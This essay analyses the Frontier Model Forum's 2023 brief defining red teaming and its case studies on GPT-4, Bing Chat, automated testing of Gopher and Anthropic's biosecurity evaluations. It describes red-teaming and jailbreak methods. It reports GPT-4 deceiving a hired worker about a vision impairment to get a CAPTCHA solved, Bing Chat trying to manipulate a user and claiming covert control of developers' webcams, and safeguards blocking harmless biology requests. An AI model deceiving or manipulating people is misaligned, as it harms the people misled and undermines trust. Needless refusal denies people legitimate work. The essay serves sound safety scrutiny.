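# The Frontier Model Forum's 2023 brief "What is Red Teaming?"

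## What the brief says and where it came from

The Frontier Model Forum's *What is Red Teaming?* is a document of a few pages about how companies test AI models for dangerous flaws. It contains a one-paragraph definition of red teaming and four short case studies, one from each of the Forum's founding companies: Microsoft on Bing Chat, OpenAI on GPT-4, Google DeepMind on the language model Gopher, and Anthropic on the help its models might give to someone planning biological harm. The brief is dated 24 October 2023 in the Forum's *Publications* list, which makes it the Forum's oldest issue brief by six months.

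The Forum said in the opening lines that it wrote the brief because people often cited red teaming as a way to make advanced AI safe, but there was "a lack of clarity on how to define" the term.

### Red teaming before AI

Red teaming began as a military exercise. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) traces it to the tactical war games of the Prussian army in the early nineteenth century. The colour in the name dates from the Cold War, when the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union and a blue team played the United States. Computer security specialists then adopted the term. According to the *red team* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the group's job is to "emulate a potential adversary's attack or exploitation capabilities" against an organisation. *The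 Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) says that security experts or the organisation's own members plan and carry out attacks on its systems and practices, within limits that prevent lasting damage, and that a blue team may respond. Success is fairly easy to recognise in that setting because it means getting into the network.

It is harder to tell what counts as an attack on an AI model, and this became publicly apparent in August 2023 at DEF CON, a large hacker conference. *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms* (Friedler, Singh and colleagues, 2023), a policy brief from the research institute Data & Society, describes a public red teaming contest there. In 50-minute sessions, more than 2,200 people attempted 21 challenges on eight language models, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number. Judges accepted about half of the submissions. The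 organisers had fixed the challenges in advance, so the contest could not uncover a kind of failure that nobody had thought of, and some participants doubted that it was red teaming. Friedler and colleagues wrote that nearly every conversation among the experts present was about what the term "red teaming" covers.

Part of the trouble was that "red teaming" now covered different methods. A security red team breaks into systems, whereas the visitors to DEF CON typed prompts to coax a chatbot past its restrictions. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, likened this prompting to stress testing of software. Prompting left out AI systems that do not work with language, as well as attacks such as stealing a model or corrupting its training data. Google and the chip maker NVIDIA had published accounts of their own red teaming that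 included attacks beyond prompting.

Policymakers also lacked a shared definition of red teaming, so the Forum was trying to fill a real gap. *Exploring red teaming to identify new and emerging risks* (Hicks, Guest and colleagues, 2023) reported on a workshop held on 12 September 2023 to inform the UK government. It described the term as "loosely used" and a shared taxonomy as a crucial first step. CSET warned that if a regulator required red teaming without a common definition, the requirement would be wide open to interpretation.

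### The Forum and its October announcement

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Forum on 26 July 2023. Their joint founding statement, as published by Anthropic (2023), lists four aims: to advance safety research, to identify best practices, to share knowledge with policymakers, academics and civil society, and to support uses of AI against problems such as climate change and cancer. Other developers of frontier models could join if they had a strong commitment to safety, and Amazon and Meta did so in May 2024.

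The companies defined frontier models as large machine-learning models that can handle many kinds of task and that "exceed the capabilities" of the most advanced existing models. Taken literally, this covers only models that do not exist yet. The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023) avoids this problem by using "match or exceed". The Forum did not apply its definition literally, since all four case studies in the brief concern models the companies had already built.

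In the same month the four companies made a set of voluntary commitments, which appear in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The first was to carry out "internal and external red-teaming". The companies promised to do this for every major public release of a new model more powerful than those then available, and to draw on independent experts. They also promised to give significant attention to five areas:

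- biological, chemical and radiological risks
- cyber capabilities
- the effects of letting a system use tools, including control of physical equipment
- a model's capacity to copy itself
- societal risks such as bias and discrimination

The second commitment was to set up or join a forum that would develop shared standards and best practices for frontier AI safety, possibly including future standards for red teaming. The Frontier Model Forum fits that description closely. The timing matters for reading the brief because the four companies that published this definition of red teaming in October had already promised in July to do it.

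The Frontier Model Forum publicized the brief on 25 October in a release titled *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*. The release begins with the research fund and the appointment of Meserole, who came from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. The Forum presented the brief as its first technical working group update and as part of an effort to establish "a common set of definitions of terms, concepts, and processes", so that researchers, governments and companies would have the same starting point in discussions of AI safety. The Forum was also developing a procedure for AI labs to tell one another about vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities.

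The AI Safety Fund started with over $10 million from the four companies, two individual donors (Jaan Tallinn and Eric Schmidt) and two charities (the Packard Foundation and the McGovern Foundation). It was meant to support independent researchers at universities, research institutions and startups, mainly in developing new evaluations and red teaming techniques for the potentially dangerous capabilities of frontier systems. The Forum also counted the Fund towards its members' White House pledge to help third parties find and report vulnerabilities. That is a stretch, because the pledge concerned bounties, contests and prizes for people who disclose weaknesses, which research grants resemble only loosely.

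According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025*, the Fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients in November 2025. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists the second-round projects, which range from monitors for scheming AI agents to a detector for biological threats. Only one, a project by the company Faculty AI on automated red teaming for biosecurity, has "red teaming" in its title.

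### The definition, part by part

In the brief, the Forum defines red teaming for frontier models as "a structured process for probing AI systems and products", with the purpose of "the identification of harmful capabilities, outputs, or infrastructural threats". The Forum explains few of these words.

A "structured process" excludes casual misuse, such as idly trying to make a chatbot swear. A team that works through a list of risks week by week and records the results is red teaming. However, the Forum didn't specify how much structure is required, and Microsoft described its own first tests of GPT-4 as "open ended and exploratory".

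"Systems and products" covers both AI models and the products companies build with them. GPT-4 is a model, and Bing Chat was a product that ran on it. One can have a fault that the other doesn't. For instance, a model might reliably refuse to give out a stranger's address, while an email assistant built on it leaks an address from somebody's inbox.

A harmful capability is something harmful that a model can do, whether or not anyone has asked it to, such as helping a novice troubleshoot a failed experiment with a dangerous virus. A harmful output is a particular text or image, such as a racist insult or a real person's phone number. Testers need only one bad answer to establish a harmful output, but, as Anthropic points out in its case study, establishing a capability takes precise and reliable answers across many connected tasks.

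The most obscure phrase in the definition, "infrastructural threats", could mean threats to the machinery on which a model runs, or threats that a model poses to infrastructure such as power grids. The brief's next sentence lists data, infrastructure and applications among the places to look for flaws, which favours the first reading. Examples would be someone stealing the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or adding corrupted examples to its training data. The definition covers security in this traditional sense, but the four case studies are about what models produce, and none describes a test for infrastructural threats.

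The Forum adds that red teaming "often entails" a search for flaws across the full system, "not just model outputs alone". This partly addresses CSET's complaint about the narrow focus on prompts, although "often" makes it a description of what happens and not a requirement.

The other addition is that the process repeats. Testers find a failure, the company measures how common it is on a large scale, developers introduce a mitigation (a measure to reduce the risk, such as further training, a filter or a usage rule), and the company runs its evaluations again to see whether the mitigation worked. Suppose a tester discovers that a chatbot will explain how to forge a prescription if the request is written as a scene in a play. One example doesn't show how often the trick works, so colleagues write a thousand requests in the same disguise and find that 300 succeed. The developers then train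 the model to recognise the disguise, run the same thousand requests again, and find that 20 succeed.

In this loop the Forum combines two activities that others keep separate. In the same month, the UK government used "model evaluations" for quantitative measurements that are easy to repeat, and "red teaming" for examining a system from an adversary's perspective. If a company says it has red teamed a model in the Forum's sense, a reader cannot tell whether it measured anything or only looked for examples.

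The Forum's definition also doesn't mention an attacker, although the Forum starts from the cybersecurity meaning, in which testers emulate realistic attacks to learn what an attacker can do and wants to do. The "probing" in its definition can be hostile or friendly. This is the largest departure from the older meaning. There is a case for it, because a model may give biased answers to users who intend no harm, and a definition that depended on attackers would not cover those answers.

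### The executive order's definition

Six days after the date on the brief, President Biden signed an order on AI, *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), which was in force until January 2025. It defines AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in ...". A controlled environment might be a copy of the model that ordinary users cannot reach, so a successful attack hurts nobody.

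| | The brief | The executive order |
|---|---|---|
| What testers examine | AI systems and products, in the context of frontier models | Any software, hardware, tool or other system that runs wholly or partly on AI |
| What they look for | Harmful capabilities, harmful outputs, infrastructural threats | Flaws and vulnerabilities, such as harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen or undesirable behaviour, limitations, and risks of misuse |
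| Adversarial methods | Only in the account of cybersecurity | Usual |
| Who tests | Not in the definition | Most often dedicated red teams |
| Setting | Not in the definition | Often a controlled environment, together with developers |
| What happens after a finding | Measurement at scale, mitigation, renewed evaluation | Not in the definition |

Harley Geiger and Tanvi Chopra pointed out in the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *AI Hacking in the White House's Executive Order* that the order describes adversarial methods as common in red teaming but doesn't require them. They concluded that the order turns red teaming into an umbrella term for many kinds of test, and they cautioned against conflating those tests. Their objection applies even more strongly to the brief, because the Forum's definition doesn't mention adversarial methods at all.

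The two texts also differ on particular cases. Software that sorts job applications and performs poorly on foreign names is a matter for red teaming under the order, because the order covers discriminatory outputs and even limitations in any AI system. Under the brief, it counts only if the software runs on a frontier model and somebody can show harm. A model that can help design a pathogen may have no flaw in the ordinary sense, since it works as its makers built it. The brief covers it directly with the words "harmful capabilities", while the order covers it through a phrase about risks from misuse.

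The order also imposed legal duties, which the brief did not. It directed NIST to write guidelines for red-teaming tests and required developers of certain powerful models to report their results to the government, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy.

### What the Forum left open

The Forum did not specify who should do the testing. The testers in the case studies include employees, outside experts and another language model. On this point the brief is weaker than the July commitments, in which the same companies promised both internal and external red teaming.

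The definition also doesn't cover access or time. It makes a great difference whether testers work with the base model, before the company deploying it has added its own safeguards, or with the finished product, and whether they have an hour or half a year. The UK government's list of practices is much more specific. It includes independent evaluators with expertise in the subject, sufficient time, versions of the model without safety mitigations, the ability to train the model further, access to all components of the deployed system where possible, and permission to discuss the results. These were suggestions, not rules, and they concerned external evaluation in general, so the comparison is inexact. Still, the Forum's members could have agreed on a few such points for red teaming.

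The brief also does not define success. Friedler and colleagues argued that red teaming works better when everyone can agree that a tester has found a flaw. A leaked credit card number meets that condition, but people can agree that an answer is "unfair" only if they have first agreed on what fairness means. The Forum's word "harmful" raises the same difficulty.

The brief contains no rule about what a company must publish or whom it must tell. The White House commitments included public reports on red-teaming procedures and on the results of adversarial testing, but the Forum did not make either part of its definition.

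The Forum's definition therefore covers both an organised afternoon in which employees prompt a chatbot and record what they find, and a six-month project in which outside biologists test a model without safeguards. However, the Forum called its definition and case studies "a starting point". In the brief's last paragraph, Anthropic describes red teaming as "presently more art than science" and says its long-term aim is a standard process.

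## Expert testing of GPT-4 and Bing Chat

Two of the four case studies in the brief concern GPT-4. OpenAI built the model and recruited outside experts to test it. Microsoft got access to it before its public release, tested it with its own staff and built Bing Chat on it. Both companies left other records of this work, so readers can check what they wrote for the Forum.

### OpenAI's outside experts

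OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and began recruiting testers that month. According to the Frontier Model Forum's brief, 41 researchers and industry professionals took part. Their 13 fields included chemistry, biological and nuclear risks, cybersecurity, disinformation, fairness, law, education and healthcare. OpenAI chose the fields partly because earlier language models had shown risks there, and partly because users were increasingly interested in using such models in them. It first tested the areas it guessed were most dangerous, then adjusted the plan as it learned more.

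Most of this account comes almost word for word from OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a report on the model's risks and safeguards. The experts used early versions of GPT-4 and later ones with unfinished safeguards. OpenAI reports mainly on an early version that had some training in following instructions, which it was given because the experts struggled to get revealing behaviour out of the model without it.

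The brief gives a different number of experts from the earlier documents. The system card and OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) both give the number as more than 50, but the list of testers thanked at the end of each has exactly 41 names. The brief's figure probably comes from that list. OpenAI doesn't explain why the list is shorter than the total. Some testers may have preferred to stay anonymous, or the total may include the staff of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that tested the model as an organisation.

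More importantly, the brief changes "many risks" to "some risks" in a sentence from the system card, where OpenAI wrote that it had reduced risk in many areas but that "many risks still remain". The case study mentions no new safeguards that would justify the milder word, though OpenAI may have made progress in the seven months between the two documents.

OpenAI also left out a frank passage about its testers. Most of them had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and OpenAI had picked them for their research or professional experience. The company thought this had probably influenced how they judged risks and how they probed the model's politics and values. It also suspected its recruiting favoured the dangers academics and AI firms already had in mind. Without this passage, the list of 13 fields makes the coverage look broader than it was, though the brief keeps the admission that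 the exercise was "not a comprehensive evaluation of all possible risks".

The case study contains no specific findings and refers readers to the system card, whose findings include a test of whether GPT-4 could help someone obtain nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapons. Testers put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. Research with GPT-4 was faster, sometimes by several hours, and no less accurate. But many of its answers were too vague to use or contained errors that would have delayed an attacker, especially when the testers asked for instructions with many steps. The testers also failed to get the model to design new biochemical substances.

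In another test, a chemist connected GPT-4 to tools that included a literature search, a planner for chemical synthesis and a program that checked whether a compound was for sale. The system found purchasable alternatives to a harmless leukaemia drug, but OpenAI noted that the same method could find substitutes for dangerous compounds. The tester then ordered one of the proposed chemicals. The supplier insisted on a university or laboratory address, yet the parcel arrived at the tester's home.

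ARC tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and found it ineffective at this. In one task, the model told a hired worker that it had a vision impairment so that the worker would solve a CAPTCHA for it. However, ARC could not train the model further and never had the final version, which was better at solving problems and could handle longer texts. ARC's finding therefore applies to a somewhat weaker model than the one OpenAI released.

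Some findings led directly to changes. A tester had asked how to make a dangerous chemical at home with kitchen supplies, and the early model gave the steps. OpenAI collected more training data on such requests, and the released model refused. OpenAI also conceded that users could still get round the safeguards with a "jailbreak", a prompt written to make a model ignore its restrictions.

OpenAI itself had doubts about calling all this testing red teaming. In the system card, it used the term informally to cover stress testing and boundary testing as well, and said it was working towards clearer terminology, partly to avoid "false assurances". The definition it borrowed there described red teams that "adopt an attacker's mindset and methods". Seven months later, OpenAI endorsed the Forum's definition, which doesn't mention attackers.

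### Microsoft's two rounds

Microsoft learned of GPT-4 in October 2022 and expected that several of its teams would want to use the model in products. According to the Frontier Model Forum's brief, more than 20 Microsoft specialists in law, policy, security, engineering, AI research and responsible AI tried out the base model in the first round. Microsoft also gave access to a small group of national security specialists and interviewed them about what they saw. The testers' task was to find as many kinds of failure as they could, without a fixed list of risks, and to pick out areas that needed a closer look.

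The brief also calls this model "raw". It is unclear whether OpenAI had already trained it to follow instructions or to refuse some requests. Such training would have affected what the testers could find.

OpenAI may also have had a larger part in this round than the case study suggests. The brief describes only a Microsoft team, but Sarah Bird, who led Microsoft's responsible-AI engineering for the new model, spoke at the launch of Bing Chat about a red team that the company had "pulled together jointly with OpenAI". A comment under the blog post *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* reproduces her remarks.

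The second round began while Microsoft was developing Bing Chat. More than 50 Microsoft specialists tested the product with its safeguards in place, in weekly sprints. Each week they focused on selected features and risks, then gave their written findings to the teams responsible for measurement and mitigation. They had a list of risks from the first round but also found new ones, and Microsoft changed its priorities in response.

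Since single examples don't show how common a failure is, Microsoft used those from the sprints as "seeds" for large measurement datasets. Microsoft doesn't say how it produced the datasets, but *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes the same step for the image generator DALL-E 3. Testers had found prompts that produced misleading, sexually explicit or self-harm images, and OpenAI used GPT-4 to write many more like them. A classifier built from GPT-4 then checked whether the system refused each bad request or rewrote it into an acceptable one. OpenAI could easily repeat this test whenever the system changed.

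Microsoft concluded that companies need to repeatedly test both the base model and the product. Tests of the base model show the range of things that can go wrong, including some that a product's filters might hide. But many risks depend on how the model is used. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, a later account by Microsoft's red team, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) give the example of one model that helps with creative writing in one product and summarises patient records in another. An invented detail that would be welcome in a story may injure someone if it appears in a patient's summary.

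### The launch of Bing Chat

Microsoft presented Bing Chat on 7 February 2023 and opened it to a limited group of users. A week later the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose talked to it for two hours. Mollman (2023) reported in *Unnerving interactions with ChatGPT and the new Bing* that the chatbot declared its love for Roose and tried to convince him that he was unhappily married and should leave his wife. Roose admitted that he had tried to push the system out of its comfort zone. Other users had similar experiences. *Bing Unbound*, a roundup of such replies, includes the chatbot's claim to a *Verge* reporter that it had controlled its developers' webcams and could bypass their security without their noticing.

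Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab" and that it was good to have the conversation in the open. He said the chatbot moved further from reality the longer a user led it in that direction. A week and a half into the public trial, Microsoft announced that long chat sessions confused the model, and it limited users to five inputs per session.

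Scott's claim about the lab is hard to accept, because Roose needed only one evening and Microsoft had more than 50 people testing the product in weekly sprints. On 23 November 2022, eleven weeks before the launch, a user in India had already complained on a forum that a chatbot called "Sidney" was misbehaving, as Willison points out in *Notes from Bing Chat*. "Sydney" was Microsoft's internal name for Bing Chat. OpenAI had also warned Microsoft about "inaccurate or bizarre" responses before the release, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat's unhinged responses*.

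If that report is right, the main failure was the decision to launch. Red teams don't decide what to do about the problems they find. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that Microsoft's red team only identifies risks, while product teams develop the mitigations. If the report is wrong and nobody at Microsoft had seen such replies, then the testers missed a serious fault in their weekly sprints that journalists found within days. Perhaps they concentrated on single features and kept their conversations short, but this is a guess. The case study can't settle the question because it doesn't state which risks the testers found or which of those Microsoft left unfixed at launch.

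Commentators in February 2023 mostly blamed the product and its release. *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* said the model's final training appeared surprisingly poor, since many of its failures seemed new or worse than ChatGPT's. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why Bing Chat Is the Most Important Failure in AI History* noted that AI ethicists, safety researchers and technology journalists, who seldom agree, all thought Microsoft had done a bad job.

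The episode weakens the lesson that Microsoft draws in the brief. The company had tested both the base model and the product, as it recommends, and the fault still reached the public. Users found the fault after the launch, and Microsoft then mitigated it with the five-input limit. This doesn't show that the earlier testing was useless, since the testers may have caught many worse faults that Microsoft fixed without the public ever hearing of them.

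None of this is in the brief, which appeared eight months later. In an online discussion of the Forum's October 2023 announcement, one commenter objected that Bing Chat was the case most obviously connected to a failure of red teaming, and that Microsoft neither acknowledged the failure nor discussed what it would do differently. The objection is fair, because a case study of a test is much less useful if it stops before the product reaches users, and by then Microsoft knew what had happened after the release. The company's 2025 paper doesn't answer the objection either, since it mentions Bing Chat only in passing, as the first of Microsoft's AI copilots.

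### Later accounts of the companies' methods

By October 2024, Microsoft's red team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe each operation in terms of the system under test, the person the testers imitate (such as a scammer or an ordinary user who means no harm), the steps of the attack, the weakness it exploits, and the resulting harm. They think it is probably worse for an ordinary user to get harmful content by accident than for an attacker to extract the same content on purpose.

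The paper covers two kinds of test that the Bing Chat case study lacks. In the first, testers held long conversations with a chatbot while posing as people in distress, such as someone who had lost a relative or who spoke of self-harm. These tests are closer to what went wrong with Bing Chat than a search for forbidden instructions would be. In the second, testers found that an AI video-processing service relied on outdated ordinary software. An attacker could have uploaded a specially made video file and gained access to internal resources. This is an infrastructural threat under the Forum's definition and did not involve the AI model.

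Microsoft had also automated part of the work with PyRIT, a free tool that generates prompts, runs attacks and scores the answers. It can repeat an attack often enough to estimate how likely a failure is. Bullwinkel and colleagues still want people to judge answers in specialised fields such as medicine and to notice when a reply would upset someone. They separate red teaming from benchmarking, in which other Microsoft teams score models on a fixed set of questions. The Forum's brief, by contrast, treated measurement as part of one continuous process.

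OpenAI's later account focuses more on how to organise outside testers. Ahmad and colleagues give four reasons for using them: to discover new risks, to stress-test safeguards, to bring in specialist knowledge, and to get an assessment from people with fewer conflicts of interest. They also describe a trade-off missing from the GPT-4 case study. Testing an early model can influence its training, but the results may be obsolete by the time of release, while testing the finished product shows what users see but happens after they already have access.

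OpenAI had meanwhile expanded its group of outside testers to more than 100 for GPT-4o, a model that can hold spoken conversations. The testers came from 29 countries and spoke 45 languages between them. They found the model sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked, and OpenAI built safeguards and an automated test for this.

Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of testing is expensive, can harm people who spend their days reading disturbing material, and may reveal methods that criminals could copy. As models improve, testers also need more expertise to tell whether an answer is dangerous. They conclude that red teaming needs thresholds set by outsiders and a way to hold companies accountable for the risks testers discover. OpenAI and Microsoft included neither in their case studies for the Forum.

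## Automated testing of Gopher and biosecurity testing at Anthropic

People tested GPT-4 and Bing Chat by hand. Google DeepMind's case study describes automating part of this kind of testing with a language model that writes hundreds of thousands of test questions. Anthropic's describes biosecurity specialists who spent more than 150 hours testing its model. Both companies had already published longer accounts of their work.

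### How one model tests another

Google DeepMind's case study summarises a February 2022 paper by Perez, Huang and colleagues, *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. They tested Gopher, a 2021 research model with 280 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and made it act as a chatbot by placing a hand-written prompt before each conversation. Gopher was nearly two years old by October 2023, so the case study reveals little about how the company tested the models it was building at that time, although the Forum focuses on the most capable models.

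The researchers wanted to automate testing because human testers are expensive and miss things. They gave the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users provoked into posting racist messages in 2016. Microsoft later said it had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked that attack.

In this method, a "red" model generates questions, the target model answers them, and a classifier (a model that sorts outputs into categories) flags the offensive answers. Perez and colleagues used Gopher as both the red model and the target. For the classifier, they trained a much smaller version of Gopher on conversations in which paid testers had tried to provoke chatbots.

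The researchers compared four ways of generating questions. In zero-shot generation, they gave the red model no examples, just the line "List of questions to ask someone:" followed by the number 1. They let it continue the list and collected half a million different questions.

In few-shot generation, the prompt also included five questions from that first batch for the red model to imitate. To favor questions that had worked, the researchers drew them at random with a probability proportional to e^(r/T), where r is the classifier's estimated probability that the reply to a question was offensive, and T was 0.1. On any one draw, they were about 3,000 times as likely to pick a question with an r of 0.9 as one with an r of 0.1.

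For supervised learning, the researchers trained the red model on the zero-shot questions that had drawn offensive replies. They made only one pass through these questions so that the model's own questions would stay varied.

Reinforcement learning trains the red model to write questions that increase a reward based on the replies. The reward was −log(1 − r), where r is the classifier's estimate of the probability that a reply is offensive. It comes to about 0.1 when r is 10% and about 4.6 when r is 99%. A model trained only on this reward tends to find one successful question and repeat it, so the researchers also penalised the model for drifting from its starting behaviour. In the training objective, the penalty had a weight α of between 0.3 and 0.4, and the reward had a weight of 1 − α.

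### Where the brief misstates the results

In the Frontier Model Forum's brief, Google DeepMind says the methods together generated about 500,000 questions "that elicited offensive responses". Half a million is the number of zero-shot questions Perez and colleagues asked. They report that only 3.7% of those questions, or 18,444, drew an offensive reply. The brief's figure is 27 times as high. The other three methods don't account for the difference, since the paper's abstract puts the offensive replies at "tens of thousands".

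Even the correct figure is uncertain, because it comes from a classifier. The researchers warn that classifiers of harmful text are often inaccurate or biased. If theirs wrongly flagged just 1% of the harmless replies, about 4,800 of the 18,444 flagged replies would be harmless. It could also have missed offensive replies. The 3.7% rate also doesn't measure how often ordinary users would have received offensive replies, since their questions may differ from the red model's.

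Google DeepMind also writes that few-shot generation, supervised learning and reinforcement learning made the questions more difficult (more likely to draw a harmful reply) "while maintaining diversity". This is true of few-shot generation. Supervised learning drew harmful replies about as often as few-shot generation, but its questions were less varied.

The trade-off was severe with reinforcement learning. At the lowest penalty, more than 40% of the questions drew an offensive reply, but 78% of all the questions contained the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?" Gopher tended to answer that it would spy on people. Questions this similar mostly expose the same weakness, so a high success rate can come from a narrow test.

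The brief's comparison with human testers matches the paper more closely. The questions generated by reinforcement learning with the strongest penalty were about as difficult and varied as the opening questions that paid testers wrote. The zero-shot questions were easier. Human and automated testing also found different faults. Thirty-six percent of the paid testers' questions were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% of the zero-shot questions, and 37 of the 100 phrases that Perez and colleagues most strongly associated with offensive replies didn't appear in the paid testers' collection. Perez and colleagues recommended automated testing as a complement to manual testing, and Google DeepMind says the same in the brief.

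### Other faults in Gopher

The brief also lists leaked data, contact details and bias as kinds of harm, but gives no results for them. Perez and colleagues found that 1,709 replies to the zero-shot questions repeated at least 13 consecutive words of training data. In 821 of these, the passage occurred only once in the training data, so even rare text could leak. They then asked 100,000 questions about phone numbers, and 3,206 of the replies contained one. Some were real people's mobile numbers, and Gopher gave a hospital's number as its own.

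The researchers looked for bias by having the red model invent names of groups and questions about them. Gopher was offensive more often about white men than about Jains, for example, and the researchers suspected this was because of the prompt that made it act as a chatbot. The red model's list of groups included gnomes, which is one reason the researchers wanted people to review the results.

The brief leaves out another experiment, in which the red model held conversations of up to 16 turns with Gopher. When the red model tried to provoke Gopher, the share of offensive replies tended to rise as the conversation went on, and the researchers recommended ending offensive conversations as early as possible. This finding came a year before Bing Chat also went wrong in long conversations, which makes Kevin Scott's claim about the lab even harder to accept.

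Some of the findings could help developers fix problems. For example, Gopher tended to repeat a joke about dyslexic people that appeared 546 times in its training data, so developers could delete the joke before training the next model. The Forum includes mitigation and retesting in its account of red teaming, but the case study describes neither.

Automated testing depends on a program being able to recognise a bad answer. A short program can spot a phone number, and a classifier can learn to spot most insults. It is much harder to tell whether a page of laboratory advice is correct or would help somebody who wanted to cause an epidemic, and Anthropic used human experts to judge this.

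### Anthropic's work with biosecurity experts

Anthropic's case study concerns risks to national security and uses biology as the test area. The company had described the project three months earlier in *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), published the day the Forum was founded.

The work starts with a threat model, a statement of who might cause harm, how, and what obstacles they now face. Anthropic and the experts choose the most serious threats, identify the most important obstacles, and design tasks to test whether a model could help someone overcome them. For example, if the experts believe that most would-be attackers fail because they can't work out why an experiment went wrong, they might describe failed experiments to the model and see whether it finds the cause.

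Next, the experts question the model at length. Anthropic taught them to jailbreak it and gave them a secure interface without the monitoring that applies to the public. Anthropic then turns what they learn into mitigations and quantitative tests. Expert sessions are hard to reproduce, but Anthropic can rerun a fixed set of questions based on them to see whether later models do better.

Together, the experts spent more than 150 hours on this over six months, or about six hours a week. Anthropic thought such a project needs more than 100 hours. It didn't say how many experts took part, and it withheld the detailed findings as too sensitive. Outsiders therefore can't check its conclusions the way they can check Google DeepMind's numbers.

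Anthropic argues that real harm takes reliable help with many tasks, not one worrying answer, and a rough calculation supports this. Suppose an attacker's project has 20 steps and a model gives correct advice on each step 90% of the time. If the errors are independent and the attacker can't spot them, the chance of getting through all 20 steps is 0.9^20, or about 12%. At 99% per step, it is about 82%. Modest gains in reliability can therefore matter more than any single alarming reply. A skilled attacker who could spot the errors would do better than these figures suggest.

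Most of the case study repeats Anthropic's July post, with some important cuts. In July, Anthropic worried that a model without mitigations could speed up an attacker's work and enable tasks the attacker couldn't otherwise do. It judged both effects "likely small today, but growing relatively fast". The brief omits the worry about enabling new tasks and this estimate, though it does attribute the danger to "future generations" of models, which conveys some of the same caution.

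The July post was also more specific about remedies. Changes in training had helped the model distinguish harmful from harmless biology, and classifiers had made it harder to collect many expert answers in a row. Anthropic had already deployed both. In the brief, Anthropic mentions only "appropriate mitigations" and leaves out the post's call for impartial third parties to conduct national security evaluations. That call would have been a useful addition to the brief's definition, which doesn't specify who should test.

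### The forecast and Anthropic's later decisions

Both texts contain Anthropic's forecast that, without mitigations, such risks "may be actualized in the next two to three years". Counting from the brief, that period ended in October 2026. The forecast is hard to score because "actualized" could mean that models become capable of giving serious help or that somebody uses one in an attack. It also applies only to models without mitigations, and Anthropic has since added safeguards, so the absence of an attack would not prove it wrong. A more practical test is whether the models became capable enough to give serious help.

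Anthropic made its first major decision on this in May 2025, 22 months after the July post. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out needing them. The threshold was whether a model could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not determined that Claude Opus 4 crossed it. The company called the measure a precaution and said it might return to the earlier safeguards.

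The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers that check a model's inputs and outputs to block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. Anthropic used a language model to write their training examples, much as Google DeepMind had used one to write questions for Gopher. In Anthropic's tests, attackers still found a few jailbreaks that might work, and the company says it found effective remedies.

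By 2026 Anthropic's position was firmer. It released its strongest models in two forms, Fable for the general public and Mythos, which has looser safeguards, for approved organisations. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident that the model can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make known chemical or biological weapons, but it "conservatively" assumes that the model can. With the safeguards in place, Anthropic considers the risk of catastrophe low but "still not negligible".

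A higher threshold concerns novel weapons. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists. In the June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model did not cross this threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It added that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an update to this threshold, so judgments made before and after the change may not be directly comparable.

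The safeguards hinder legitimate researchers. In August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests it blocked on Fable 5 by about 85%, because too many of the blocked requests were harmless, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. Work that could serve both good and harmful ends, such as virology and toxicology, remained blocked. Biomedical organisations can apply for access to Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

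### What remains in dispute

The evidence is strongest for work on paper and on computers. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which participants had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with an unrestricted Claude 4 model scored much higher than those with only the internet, and their plans contained far fewer critical failures. An earlier trial with a previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a less clear result. Novices using it did somewhat better than a control group, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail, according to Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk*.

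Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) also found a large effect in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. Across eight sets of computer-based tasks, novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models working alone often did better than the novices who used them. Many novices evidently didn't know how to get the best out of a model, so a more practised user may get more help than the study measured.

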